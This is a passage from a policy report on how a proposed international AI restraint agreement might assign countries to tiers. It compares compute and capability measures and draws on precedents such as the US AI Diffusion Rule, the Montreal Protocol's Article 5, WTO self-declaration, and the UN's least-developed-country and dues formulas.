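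The first two measures, location and control, can rank countries in opposite orders. Suppose country A hosts 100,000 AI chips, but a foreign company owns and uses 90,000 of them. Country B hosts 5,000 and rents 60,000 abroad. A has 20 times as many chips as B by location, but B has 65,000 to A's 10,000 by control. The right figure depends on the duty. Inspectors must go where the chips are, so their visits should follow location. A government that has to stop its companies from training banned models needs to know which chips they control worldwide.

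Rented chips are also less secure than chips at home. Stauffacher reports that strikes on large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries outside the conflict. A country that rents most of its compute could lose it suddenly, so counting rented chips in full may overstate its lasting capability.

Counting buildings is even less reliable. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, uses a database that lists about 369 data centres in China and roughly 500 each in Germany and the United Kingdom. China is not behind either country in AI, but the count treats a small site for ordinary websites the same as a huge one full of AI chips. Sources also disagree on the count. The report gives the United States over 5,400 data centres in one place and over 4,438 in another.

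Private investment figures exaggerate some gaps in AI capability between countries. Cai and Guan put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. Yet Scher and colleagues judged late that year that the nearest Chinese company was only about six months behind. State spending and cheaper methods could explain part of the mismatch between investment and capability.

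Headcounts have a similar weakness. So few people work on frontier AI that a few job offers could change a small country's position. Scher and colleagues counted 199 authors on the report for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier, and 1,135 on the one for Google's Gemini 1.5. They estimated that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier development.

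Tested capability is closest to what an agreement is meant to control, and Scher and colleagues would prefer it for their limits. But nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a test comes too late to prevent the training. Scholefield and colleagues add that small changes to a test's wording can significantly change the result. A government that wanted a lower tier would also have reason to submit a weaker model. Tests are much more useful for deciding whether a particular model is too dangerous to continue than for ranking countries.

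### Why compute thresholds age

A compute threshold is easier to check, but the capability it corresponds to rises every year. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall to a third each year. At that rate, after *t* years a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today with 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ FLOP. The table also shows how long the run would take on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that could stay unregistered under their draft.

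| Years from now | FLOP needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

After about 4.2 years, the run needs less than 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring starts in the draft. A developer could then match one of today's largest permitted models without reporting anything. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes training much more efficient. If the ban worked, the threshold would take longer to become outdated, but a few researchers with ordinary computers are much harder to detect than a large data centre. The threefold rate is also only an average. The transformer alone was worth about two years of progress, and the pace may have changed since 2024.

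A fixed compute line would become a poor guide to which tier a country belongs in. A country could stay below the line while its models became much more dangerous. Later, as chips got cheaper, countries would cross the line with models that had become ordinary. Regular reviews of the line would help. Drafters could also define it as a share of the world's largest known training run, say a tenth, so that it rose automatically. But a country would then drop to a lower tier whenever the leaders increased their compute enough, even though its own models were as dangerous as before. A relative line would therefore suit safety duties badly, though it would suit payments and benefits, which depend on a country's position compared with others.

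### Capability from open-weight models

A country can also gain capability without training a model itself. When a developer releases an open-weight model, it publishes the numerical values the model learned, and anyone with enough chips can run or modify it. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A country can download the model and get the result of that training while its own largest training run remains zero.

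Modifying a model takes much less compute than training one. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using models that are already public, so they limit further training of them to 10²³ FLOP. That limit is about 2.5% of the compute originally used to train DeepSeek-R1. A small amount of further training can still be valuable. Stauffacher argues that adapting open models gives developing countries most of what they need from AI at a fraction of the cost.

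Downloadable models make the measures harder to use. Ranking countries by their largest training run makes a country that relies on downloaded models look as if it has no AI. Tested capability hardly separates countries, because every country with enough chips is at least as capable as the best open model. The number of chips still separates them, because it limits how many copies of a model a country can run at once. It would also make sense to keep a country's reporting duties separate from its claim to benefits. A government with a large stock of chips could run thousands of copies of a foreign model, so it should report the chips even if it is poor enough to receive help.

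### How the weights decide the tier

Because any one measure has faults, drafters may want to combine several into an index. The invented example below scores three countries from 0 to 100 on compute, models and talent, and puts a country in the upper tier if its index is 60 or more. One version of the index gives compute 60% of the weight and models and talent 20% each, while a second gives compute 20% and models and talent 40% each.

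| Country | Compute | Models | Talent | Index with compute at 60% | Index with compute at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 30 | 30 | 66 (upper) | 42 (lower) |
| Q | 30 | 70 | 80 | 48 (lower) | 66 (upper) |
| R | 55 | 50 | 60 | 55 (lower) | 55 (lower) |

P and Q swap tiers although no fact about either has changed. If *w* is the weight on compute and the other two measures share the rest equally, P's index is 30 + 60*w* and Q's is 75 − 45*w*. P is in the upper tier if *w* is at least a half, and Q is if *w* is at most a third. Between those values, neither country is in the upper tier. Each government would therefore clearly prefer a particular value of *w* and have technical reasons to defend it.

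The scoring method can also move a country to a different tier when its own compute has not changed. If P scores 90 on compute because it has 90% of the leading country's stock, its score falls to 45 when the leader doubles that stock. If compute has a 60% weight in the index, P's index drops from 66 to 39 and P leaves the upper tier.

Averages can also hide an important strength. P's weak models and talent offset its strong compute, but a government with that many chips could download a model and hire people to adapt it. An AI agreement would usually be safer with a separate measure for each duty. For example, inspection duties could depend on how many chips a country hosts, and payments on its national income. Governments could still argue about where to set each threshold, but they could not use a low score on one measure to offset a high score on another.

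### A real attempt to sort countries

Cai and Guan come close to building such an index for the Global South. They grade countries' capability as low, medium or medium-high, based on infrastructure, research, capital and industry, talent, and institutions. They leave out "high" because almost no country in the group comes near the United States or China on every dimension. They then combine each country's grade with its policy goals to sort the countries into four types.

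"Development-first" countries, which include most of Africa, use AI mainly to improve public services and reduce poverty. "Rule-balancing" countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, coordinate through flexible regional rules. "Sovereignty-shaping" countries, such as India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, have the highest capability grade and want to write their own rules. "External-embedding" countries, such as the Pacific islands, have the weakest capability and mostly adopt rules from elsewhere.

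The report supports its sorting with two global rankings, internet use and a count of data centres. Five of its countries show how loosely the types follow these figures:

| Country | Type (capability grade) | AI readiness rank | Innovation rank | Internet use (%) | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Sovereignty-shaping (medium-high) | 77 | 56 | 83 | 65 |
| Egypt | Sovereignty-shaping (medium-high) | 52 | 86 | 75 | 13 |
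| Malaysia | Rule-balancing (medium) | 38 | 33 | 98 | 115 |
| Nigeria | Development-first (low to medium) | 70 | 113 | 41 | 28 |
| Uruguay | External-embedding (weak) | 55 | 62 | 92 | 10 |

Malaysia is ahead of Mexico and Egypt on all four indicators but belongs to a type with a lower capability grade. Mexico ranks below Nigeria on government readiness for AI but is two types "above" it in capability. Uruguay is in the weakest type although it beats Nigeria on every indicator except data centres.

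There are reasonable explanations. The types also reflect market size, capital and influence in international bodies, and Mexico has a much larger economy than Uruguay. Cai and Guan wanted to explain why governments choose different policies, and they avoided a ranking because it would suggest that all countries are in the same race. They also stress that a classification describes a country's policy at one moment and can change.

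The method works well enough for that purpose, and it makes a good case against putting the whole Global South in one tier. It would cause trouble as a basis for treaty duties. Policy goals are part of the test, so a government could try to change its type by rewriting its national AI strategy. The method also requires hard data from at least two or three categories and a cross-check, but it has no weights or cut-off scores, so Mexico's government could not recalculate its own type or prove a mistake.

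## Deciding who places a country in a tier: fixed list, formula or self-declaration

Once drafters have chosen what to measure, someone still has to apply the measure to each country. Drafters can name the countries in each tier, as the UNFCCC does in Annex I and as the United States tried for AI chips in 2025. They can write a formula that assigns countries to tiers based on data, like the one in the 1987 ozone treaty. Or they can let each country declare its own tier, much as governments set their own targets under the Paris Agreement. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, declare for themselves whether they are developing countries.

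### The AI Diffusion Rule, a list written by the supplier

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued new limits on exports of advanced AI chips. The rule's official title was "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" (Mayer Brown, *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, 2025), but most people call it the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS sorted every country into one of three groups.

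| Group | Members | Access to advanced US chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 others, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany and Ireland | Almost unlimited |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the Gulf states | Capped |
| Bottom | About two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran | Almost none |

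In the middle group, ordinary buyers in each country could together import up to 50,000 GPUs, the type of chip used for AI. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, a government could double this cap by signing an agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the cap. Companies that passed a security review could buy far more outside the cap, up to about 320,000 chips over two years for a company based in a middle-group country.

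The cap was the same for every country in the group, so it came to about 35 chips per million people in India and more than 8,000 per million in Singapore. It was also generous by the standards of the AI treaty proposals. If 10,000 H100s need about four months for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the 50,000 allowed under the cap would need less than a month. The cap would have made it hard for a middle-group country to match the largest American data centres, but would not have stopped it from training a powerful model.

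BIS sorted countries mainly by how far Washington trusted them to keep chips away from China and other rivals. Capability played little part, since New Zealand was in the top group and Israel in the middle one. A formal alliance was neither enough nor required, since Poland, a NATO member, was in the middle group and neutral Ireland was in the top one. The rule set no score that a middle-group country could reach to move up.

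Governments in the middle group objected at once. The European Commission protested on the day of publication because the tiers split the EU's single market, with 17 of its 27 members in the middle group. Poland's government also complained. Many of these friendly governments had few AI chips and no plans to buy 50,000, so the ranking itself probably offended them as much as the limit did.

The list never took full effect. BIS had given exporters 120 days to comply, until 15 May 2025, and a year for some of the security requirements. On 12 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS told its officers not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The department cited the burden on American companies and the harm to relations with dozens of countries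 that the rule had put in a second tier. The change of president also mattered, so objections from abroad were at most one cause.

In January, the law firm Gibson Dunn wrote in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) that it expected the concerns behind the rule to continue under President Trump. Controls on China continued, but the United States dropped the three country groups and has since relied mainly on licences and on deals with individual governments. In the same week that it dropped the rule, it agreed to help build a huge AI campus in the United Arab Emirates, a middle-group country.

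A supplier can impose a list on its own. BIS wrote its list without asking any of the countries on it, and could have enforced it because American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips. But the next administration could cancel the list just as easily. Annex I is much harder to change because nearly 200 governments would have to agree. A fixed list therefore tends to be too hard to correct if many governments control it, and too easy to abandon if only one does.

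### The formula in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its 198 parties include almost every country. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals got extra time to comply, and since 1990 a Multilateral Fund has paid their extra costs. Diplomats call them Article 5 countries, after the article that sets the criteria for this treatment.

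The treaty text, on UNEP's *Article 5* page, lets a party delay the original controls by ten years if it is "a developing country" and consumes less than 0.3 kilograms per head each year of the substances in the protocol's Annex A, which are the main CFCs and halons. The party had to meet the consumption test on the day the protocol took effect for it or at any later time until 1 January 1999.

Because the test is per head, it ignores a country's total consumption. A country of one billion people could use almost 300,000 tonnes a year and pass, while a country of three million would fail at 900 tonnes. This suited the delay's purpose of letting poor countries meet their "basic domestic needs", but the formula could not be used to identify the countries whose consumption most affected the ozone layer.

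The article does not define "developing country". At their first meeting in May 1989, the parties listed the countries that would count as developing (Ecolex, *Decision I/12E*, 1989). Three years later they considered criteria, and in UNEP's *Decision IV/7* they noted advice to adopt none and to judge each application for developing-country status individually. Since then, the treaty's test has been a consumption formula applied to a fixed list.

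Within that list, the formula at first moved countries in both directions. The table draws on UNEP's *Decision V/4*, which applied the consumption test in 1993, and, for later cases, on UNEP's *Definitions and classification*, an index of the parties' decisions.

| Year | Country | Change | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Cyprus, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates | Placed outside Article 5 | Consumption above 0.3 kg per head |
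| 1993 | Bahrain, Malta | Moved into Article 5 | Consumption below 0.3 kg per head |
| 1996–2004 | Georgia, Moldova, South Africa, Kyrgyzstan, Armenia, Turkmenistan | Sought developing-country status | Own application |
| 2000–2013 | Slovenia, Malta, Cyprus, Romania, Croatia | Left the developing-country list | Own request |
| 2023 | China | Remained on the list | Request by the United States |

The 1993 decision is the best evidence for a formula. All six countries with high consumption were outside Annex I of the climate treaty, and five of them still are. The parties to the ozone treaty denied these governments lighter duties only a year after the climate treaty had given them lighter duties without a test. They could exclude Singapore by noting that its consumption was above the limit already in the ozone treaty, without having to decide whether it was a developed country.

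Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were both rich by 2023, yet they had Article 5 status again, presumably because their consumption had fallen below the line, as the 1993 decision allowed. It makes some sense for a treaty about chemicals to reward a country for using less of them, but falling consumption is no reason to excuse a rich country from paying. The parties foresaw part of this problem in 1994. Under UNEP's *Decision VI/5*, a developing country that moved into Article 5 after being outside it would owe nothing to the Multilateral Fund, but the parties urged it not to ask the fund for money either.

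The parties also softened the penalty for exceeding the limit. Paragraph 2 of the article forbids Article 5 countries to exceed 0.3 kilograms per head, but in 1992 the parties agreed in UNEP's *Decision IV/15* to consider such cases individually when the country asked. A committee could then recommend a schedule of reductions or technical and financial help, and the country could keep its status.

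They were stricter about missing figures. The secretariat could give a country with incomplete data provisional Article 5 status for two years, with one extension of up to two more years if the country had asked for help. A country could correct its figures, but the correction could not change its classification for that year, which removed one reason to revise the figures after seeing the result.

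Under the protocol, countries have since phased out nearly all CFCs and halons, so practically every country, including the United States, would now pass the test of 0.3 kilograms per head. Only the term "developing country" still separates the groups, and the parties had decided against defining it. An AI agreement that sorted countries by a banned activity could have the same problem. If every country stopped training models above the limit, the number of such runs would be zero for all of them and could no longer be used to sort them.

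When governments wanted finer distinctions, they made new groups. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that warm the climate. Developed countries had to cut them by 40% by 2024, most Article 5 countries had to freeze them that year, and the other ten could wait until 2028. The ten include India, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Kuwait. They got more time because it was uncertain whether alternative coolants would work in their hot climates, but this gave some of the richest countries in the world the latest deadline.

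### The US request to reclassify China

When the US Senate considered the Kigali Amendment in September 2022, Senators Mike Lee and Dan Sullivan proposed a condition requiring the State Department to ask for China to lose its developing-country status under the protocol. The Senate accepted the condition by 96 votes to 0 and then approved the amendment. *UN Montreal Protocol meeting begins in Nairobi*, a post by the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, calls the approval a very bad move that the condition made somewhat better. Support for the condition was therefore much broader than support for the treaty. The condition probably made the treaty easier to approve, much as a Chinese commitment might have done for Kyoto.

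The United States put a draft decision on the agenda for the parties' meeting in Nairobi in October 2023. On the opening day, China asked the parties to delete the item, and delegates argued about whether they could discuss it. UNEP's *Report of the Thirty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2023) gives both sides' arguments.

China relied on the 1992 advice against criteria. Its delegate argued that, under that decision, a change in a country's status began with an application from that country, and that no party had ever tried to change another's status. The delegate said the US proposal therefore violated sovereignty and would damage trust just as developing countries were starting to limit HFCs. China also said that the original lists reflected historical responsibility, that developing countries had emitted far less in total and per head, and that a few economic figures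 could not show that China was developed.

The United States replied that it had submitted the item on time and that the parties normally discussed even controversial proposals. It added that the parties had reclassified countries before and that the 1992 decision called for considering cases individually. It also said that since 1989 China had become the world's second-largest economy and the largest producer and consumer of the controlled substances, with leading companies in the industries that used them.

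Kantai, Nyingi and colleagues (2023), in *MOP 35 Highlights*, a daily report from the meeting, name the countries that took sides:

- Russia, Brazil and Guinea-Bissau said that countries should nominate themselves.
- The Gambia dismissed the proposal as "trivial politicking", and Cuba and Venezuela warned about the precedent.
- Kuwait wanted a wider set of indicators than economic growth.
- Bahrain recalled that the parties had always decided on the basis of consumption.
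- Australia and Canada supported keeping the item on the agenda, on procedural grounds.
- Japan said that the treaty's financial arrangements should reflect changes in countries' economic standing.

China was right that the situation was new. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023) confirms that countries had moved before only by nominating themselves, and that none had ever nominated another. But self-nomination was a practice, and the treaty did not require it. In 1993 the parties had placed six countries outside Article 5 on the basis of their figures, and nothing in that decision suggests they had asked for this. Bahrain's point was therefore closer to the original design. It also helped China, whose consumption was below the threshold.

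The US argued more convincingly about how much China had changed than about what should follow. The protocol had no threshold for the size of an economy, so the parties could accept every American figure and still have no rule that classified China as developed. China's appeal to history had a similar weakness, because China named no level of past emissions at which a country would lose its status as a developing country.

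### Why European governments would not back it

Most of the EU officials who discussed the request by email were reluctant to support it, even though the EU had long wanted large emerging economies to do more on climate and its members help to finance the Multilateral Fund. Their emails from August to October 2023, which form Wilmart's *Montreal Protocol* (2023), show why.

The Czech Republic was ready to co-sponsor the proposal. Poland welcomed it and wanted to go further, because a whole group of countries no longer looked like developing ones. Sweden also thought China should no longer count as developing, but refused to co-sponsor because it saw no technical grounds. China was still eligible for development aid under the OECD's rules and was below 0.3 kilograms per head.

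Germany noted that Chile, Uruguay, Saudi Arabia and Singapore were already too rich for that aid and still had Article 5 status. Singling out China, which was poorer per head, would look political. Finnish officials answered that Singapore had voluntarily changed its status. Even specialists who worked with the list therefore disagreed about which countries were on it.

Several governments also worried about a sudden change in duties. Sweden calculated that if China became a developed country under the protocol on 1 January 2025, China would immediately have to cut HFCs by 40%, whereas its existing schedule required only a freeze. The required cut in HCFCs, an older group of coolants, would jump from 67.5% to 100%. Poland and Finland preferred to keep China's schedule unchanged and restrict only its access to money.

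Something close to this had already happened. French officials described an informal understanding under which Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates kept Article 5 status and its later deadlines but did not ask the Multilateral Fund for money. Germany thought China might likewise continue to forgo funding for HFCs. Such an arrangement can work when the parties want to avoid a quarrel, but it has no formal decision behind it, and outsiders can hardly check whether a country keeps its word.

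Finland's legal experts suggested a more durable solution. They read "developing country" as a country eligible for aid under the OECD's list, which removes countries whose income has been above the World Bank's high-income line for three years. China would lose Article 5 status once it left the list, without anyone having to accuse it of anything. The Finns believed that China had already been above the line for one year, but the French gave its income as $12,850 per head, below a line of $13,845, and China had still not crossed it by July 2026. If it crosses in the next annual update and stays above, the three years would run until 2029. The bigger difficulty is that nobody had agreed to this reading, and the parties do not follow it in practice, as the countries that Germany listed show.

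### What happened after Nairobi

The delegates in Nairobi left the item on the agenda in square brackets, with a footnote about informal talks, and never returned to it in plenary. Some delegates predicted that it would stay "parked within the process for a long time", Kantai and colleagues reported. At the same meeting, the parties approved a record budget of $965 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2024–2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–27 October 2023* (2023). The EU had feared most that the dispute would disrupt the treaty's normal business, but it did not.

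Congress has kept pressing for China's reclassification. CEI's *No more taxpayer dollars for environmental treaties* reports that US law now requires the State Department to ask for it, but China's status has not changed. In September 2026, a Chinese vice minister announced that China had phased out about 720,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, more than half of the total for all developing countries. Xinhua's *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (2026) reported this as a success. The comparison still counts China as a developing country, but it also supports the American point about size, since no other country in the group has had nearly as much to phase out.

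The Montreal Protocol has worked well even though its list of developing countries is outdated. Every country has duties under it, and developing countries get only a limited delay. China's place on the list therefore affects when it must act and who pays, whereas under Kyoto, countries outside Annex I had no target. Putting a country in the wrong tier does less damage if the tier only delays a duty, provided that the delay is short relative to how quickly the danger grows. A ten-year delay was acceptable for coolants but would be far too long for frontier AI.

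### Self-declaration at the World Trade Organization

WTO agreements contain about 150 provisions for "special and differential treatment" of developing countries, according to The Standard's *China will not seek new WTO special and differential treatment*. They include longer deadlines, smaller commitments and help putting the rules into practice. The agreements do not define a developing country, so members declare their own status, according to Lenk's *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country*, written for Sweden's National Board of Trade. Other members can object when a country uses a particular benefit, but no one can revoke its developing-country status.

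Self-declaration lets countries join without an argument over their status. Governments also know things about their own economies that a single indicator misses. But a country has no reason to give up a useful label. About two-thirds of WTO members call themselves developing, and Singapore and South Korea did so long after they became rich.

In early 2019, the United States proposed to end this with a formula. A member would lose special treatment in future negotiations if it met any one of four tests:

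1. It belonged to the OECD or had begun to join.
2. It belonged to the G20.
3. The World Bank classed it as high-income.
4. It accounted for at least 0.5% of world trade in goods.

South Korea met all four criteria. China met two, as a G20 member and one of the world's largest traders. India met the same two, although its income per head was much lower. China, India and others opposed the proposal, and because the WTO works by consensus, it was not adopted.

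Pressure on individual members worked better. In July 2019, President Trump told his trade officials to seek changes at the WTO and gave them 90 days. Without substantial progress, the United States would stop treating as developing any country that it thought did not qualify. South Korea announced its decision on 25 October, as the 90 days ran out.

| Member | Announced | Pressure or reward | What it gave up | What it kept |
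|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | March 2019 | US support for its bid to join the OECD | Special treatment in new negotiations | Benefits under existing agreements |
| Singapore | September 2019 | US criticism of rich members that claimed the label | Special treatment in new negotiations | Benefits under existing agreements |
| South Korea | October 2019 | US deadline and threat | Special treatment in future negotiations | Existing protection for its farmers |
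| China | September 2025 | US criticism, and the chance to appear as a defender of the WTO | New special treatment in current and future negotiations | Developing-country status and existing benefits |

South Korea gave up little immediately. Its government promised to protect farming, the most sensitive industry, and kept a 513% tariff on rice imported above a quota. No new agreement on agriculture was close, so the country might never have had the chance to claim the benefits it gave up.

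China followed six years later, when Premier Li Qiang announced in New York on 23 September 2025 that it would not seek new special treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. Lenk concludes that China can no longer demand weaker obligations in new agreements. But in AP's *China gives up developing-country benefits to boost WTO*, the Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang says that China "will always be a developing country", and that developing status and special treatment are related but distinct. Chinese state broadcaster CGTN's *What China's decision to forgo seeking new SDT in WTO means* (2025) also stresses that China was not giving up the status.

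China kept the terms on which it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, when existing members made it accept less than the full set of developing-country benefits. It may spend up to 8.5% of the value of a crop on trade-distorting subsidies without counting them towards its subsidy limit, compared with 10% for most developing countries and 5% for developed countries. This negotiated figure has probably restrained China more than the developing-country label has helped it.

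The motives are harder to separate in China's case. Fortune (2025) reported that the decision removed an old dispute with the United States that had blocked agreement on WTO reform. But American tariffs on Chinese goods were also high at the time, and China had long wanted to look like the responsible party. Xinhua's *China's decision not to seek new special treatment at WTO* (2025) presented the move as the commitment of a major developing country. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, publicly applauded it as the result of many years of work, according to CCPIT's *China safeguards multilateral trade, advances GDI* (2025). China gave up little for this prestige, since it lost only future benefits and kept the developing-country label.

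WTO members gave up their claims to special treatment when pressure or prestige outweighed the benefit they lost. All four cases in the table fit this pattern, though none of those countries had much to lose in the short term. India has kept its claim because special treatment matters far more for its farm policy. Self-declaration therefore works best once countries no longer value a benefit, and fails while they still use it.

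### Whose consent each method needs

A formula for placing countries in tiers helps only if nobody has to consent to its result. Otherwise, it is just an argument in an ordinary negotiation. In 1993, the ozone treaty already contained a threshold, and the parties only recorded the result. In 2023, they had no usable threshold left, so moving China would have needed a new decision. German officials noted in the emails in Wilmart that a vote was possible in principle, but the parties had taken every decision so far by consensus, and China was unlikely to agree. The US formula at the WTO had clear numbers, but it also needed the agreement of the countries that would lose from it.

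The comparison is imperfect because the countries in 1993 were small and had much less at stake than China did 30 years later. A powerful state can ignore a result it dislikes or leave the treaty. But under a formula, it would have to break a rule it had accepted, which looks worse than withholding consent.

In an AI restraint agreement, inspections would be the easiest duty to assign by formula. Suppose every country with more than 10,000 advanced chips had to accept resident inspectors. An agency could count the chips and publish the result, and the parties would not vote on whether a country was an AI power. They would mainly dispute the count, as they did under the ozone treaty, where status depended on figures that governments reported themselves. Countries have more reason to hide chips than they had to hide coolants, so the agency would need its own evidence, such as sales records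 from chip makers. It could also assume that a country was above the threshold until it reported, the opposite of the ozone treaty's practice of provisionally granting lighter treatment.

Self-declaration would be risky for such a duty but could work for benefits of little value. A government with a claim to 10,000 free chips, worth a little over $300 million at 2025 prices, would be unlikely to give up that claim for a few days of good publicity. It might do so if the chip suppliers threatened to stop ordinary sales, which are worth far more to a country with a growing AI industry. That threat would work on South Korea or the United Arab Emirates but much less on China, which makes some of its own chips.

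Countries might also choose a higher tier for prestige, since many governments want the world to see them as leaders in AI. If the top tier brought a seat on a body like the Executive Council proposed by Scher and colleagues, countries with almost no chips to inspect might declare themselves into it. The agreement would then need a test for entering the top tier as well as for leaving the lower one.

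A list backed by the chip-supplying countries would need the least consent, since a handful of governments could enforce it by controlling chip sales. It could also be ready long before a treaty. But the Diffusion Rule lost support even among friendly governments before it took full effect, partly because countries could not see why they were in the middle group or how to leave it. The suppliers could partly address that objection by publishing a test and applying it to their own allies, though they would have to accept that a country like Poland might pass and one like Ireland might not.

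## Writing the rules for moving between tiers

Besides a formula with thresholds, an AI restraint agreement has to specify who measures each country, how often, what happens when governments dispute the result, whether a country must agree to its own move, how much notice it gets and when the tier system expires. Two UN schemes have dealt with most of these questions for decades. One determines which countries count as least developed, and the other sets how much each member pays towards the UN's budget.

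### How a country leaves the least developed group

The UN created the category of least developed countries in 1971 for poor countries with severe obstacles to growth. Membership brings trade benefits, aid and lower UN dues. The UN Committee for Development Policy is in charge of the list, and its *Handbook on the Least Developed Country Category* (2024) describes the committee as a group of 24 experts who serve in a personal capacity. They review the list every three years, using three criteria with separate thresholds for joining and leaving. The table gives the thresholds for the 2024 review, from UN DESA's *The LDC category* (2025) and the committee's *Review of the least developed country criteria* (2023).

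| Criterion | What it covers | Joining | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | GNI per head, averaged over three years | About $1,088 or below | $1,306 or above |
| Human assets index | Health and education | 60 or below | 66 or above |
| Vulnerability index | Exposure to economic and environmental shocks | 36 or above | 32 or below |

A country joins only if it meets all three joining thresholds in a single review and agrees to join. It becomes eligible to leave once it has met at least two of the three leaving thresholds at two reviews in a row. The gap between the joining and leaving thresholds stops small changes from moving a country back and forth. For example, a country with a human assets score of 63 is too well off to join, but cannot count that score towards leaving. A country can also become eligible to leave on income alone. In 2023 the committee raised the income required for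 this to three times the normal leaving threshold. That came to $3,918 in the 2024 review.

Passing the test twice does not guarantee an exit. The committee also considers factors such as debt, climate risk and the country's own views. It then makes a recommendation to the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), and the General Assembly makes the final decision. Comoros and Myanmar had both passed at least twice by 2024, but the committee postponed its decision on them until 2027. In 2024 it recommended that Djibouti leave, but UN DESA's 2025 chart gives no leaving date for Djibouti, Kiribati or Tuvalu.

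Laos left the least developed countries (LDC) group on 24 November 2026, exactly five years after the General Assembly resolution that scheduled its exit, according to Xinhua's *Laos graduates from LDC status after decades of development progress* (2026). Bangladesh and Nepal were due to leave on the same day, but less than four weeks beforehand the General Assembly unanimously postponed their exits to 24 November 2029, according to IANS's *UN extends Nepal, Bangladesh’s LDC graduation preparatory period to 2029* (2026).

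Bangladesh asked for more time in February 2026 under a provision for crises. The committee found that the country was past all three thresholds "by a significant margin" and at very low risk of falling back, according to The Financial Express (2026). It accepted that shocks to energy supplies and trade justified some delay, provided Bangladesh carried out reforms, but preferred an extension of less than three years. Kabir (2026), in *LDC graduation deferral decision due September*, adds that three years matched the approach in all five earlier extensions. The Assembly granted the full three years. Bangladesh's transition began in 2018, so leaving will have taken at least 11 years.

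Xinhua's *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation* (2026) points out that the two countries have duty-free access to the European market and would lose it by leaving the least developed country (LDC) category. Nobody seriously disputed Bangladesh's figures, so the formula worked. The delay happened because governments could still vote to lengthen the notice period.

### How the UN recalculates every member's dues

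The UN's scale of assessments sets the percentage of the regular budget that each member pays. The General Assembly adopts a new scale every three years, which an expert committee prepares from national statistics. The UN Committee on Contributions' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024) sets out the calculation for 2025–2027:

1. Take each country's share of world GNI.
2. For countries below the World Bank's high-income line, first deduct an eighth of their foreign debt from each year's income.
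3. Reduce the share of countries whose income per head is below the world average, and charge the cost to those above it.
4. Raise any share below 0.001% to that minimum.
5. Cap the least developed countries at 0.01%.
6. Cap every country at 22%, and charge the shortfall to the others.

The committee does this once with incomes averaged over three years and once with incomes averaged over six, then averages the two results. In step 3, if *y* is a country's income per head and *Y* is the world average, the reduction is 80% × (1 − *y*/*Y*). A country with half the world average income gets a 40% reduction.

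| After this step (% of budget) | China | United States | India | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Share of world income | 18.448 | 24.976 | 3.153 | 0.460 |
| 2. Debt | 18.354 | 25.283 | 3.112 | 0.455 |
| 3. Low income per head | 19.319 | 25.283 | 1.052 | 0.169 |
| 4. Minimum rate | 19.316 | 25.283 | 1.052 | 0.168 |
| 5. Cap for least developed | 19.374 | 25.283 | 1.055 | 0.010 |
| 6. Cap for everyone | 20.004 | 22.000 | 1.106 | 0.010 |

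The Japan Times (2024) reported that China's UN assessment rate rose from 15.254% in 2022–2024 to 20.004%, exceeding 20% for the first time, while Japan's fell by about one percentage point. At 2024 budget levels, China's increase is worth about $150 million a year. Governments could charge China more without deciding whether it was a developed country. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) records that the Assembly adopted the scale by 157 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions. Under a consensus rule, any of the five opponents could have blocked it.

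Step 3 raised China's share by only about 5%, compared with 18% for Germany. China's income per head was probably above the world average in one of the two periods and below it in the other. If its income per head is above the average in both periods next time, China's rate will rise again even if its share of world income stays the same.

Other organisations use the scale too, so an update also changes what their members owe. China's proposed contribution to the World Health Organization for 2026 was $137.8 million, up from $87.6 million, according to Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*. The new scale accounts for a rise of 31%, and the rest comes from a proposed 20% increase for all members, which China argued against.

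The formula still contains political bargains. Without the cap, which governments lowered from 25% to 22% in 2001, the United States would pay 25.3%. Other members cover the difference. But governments bargain over a few constants that apply to every member, and they have kept the same method since the 2001–2003 scale.

### Who measures

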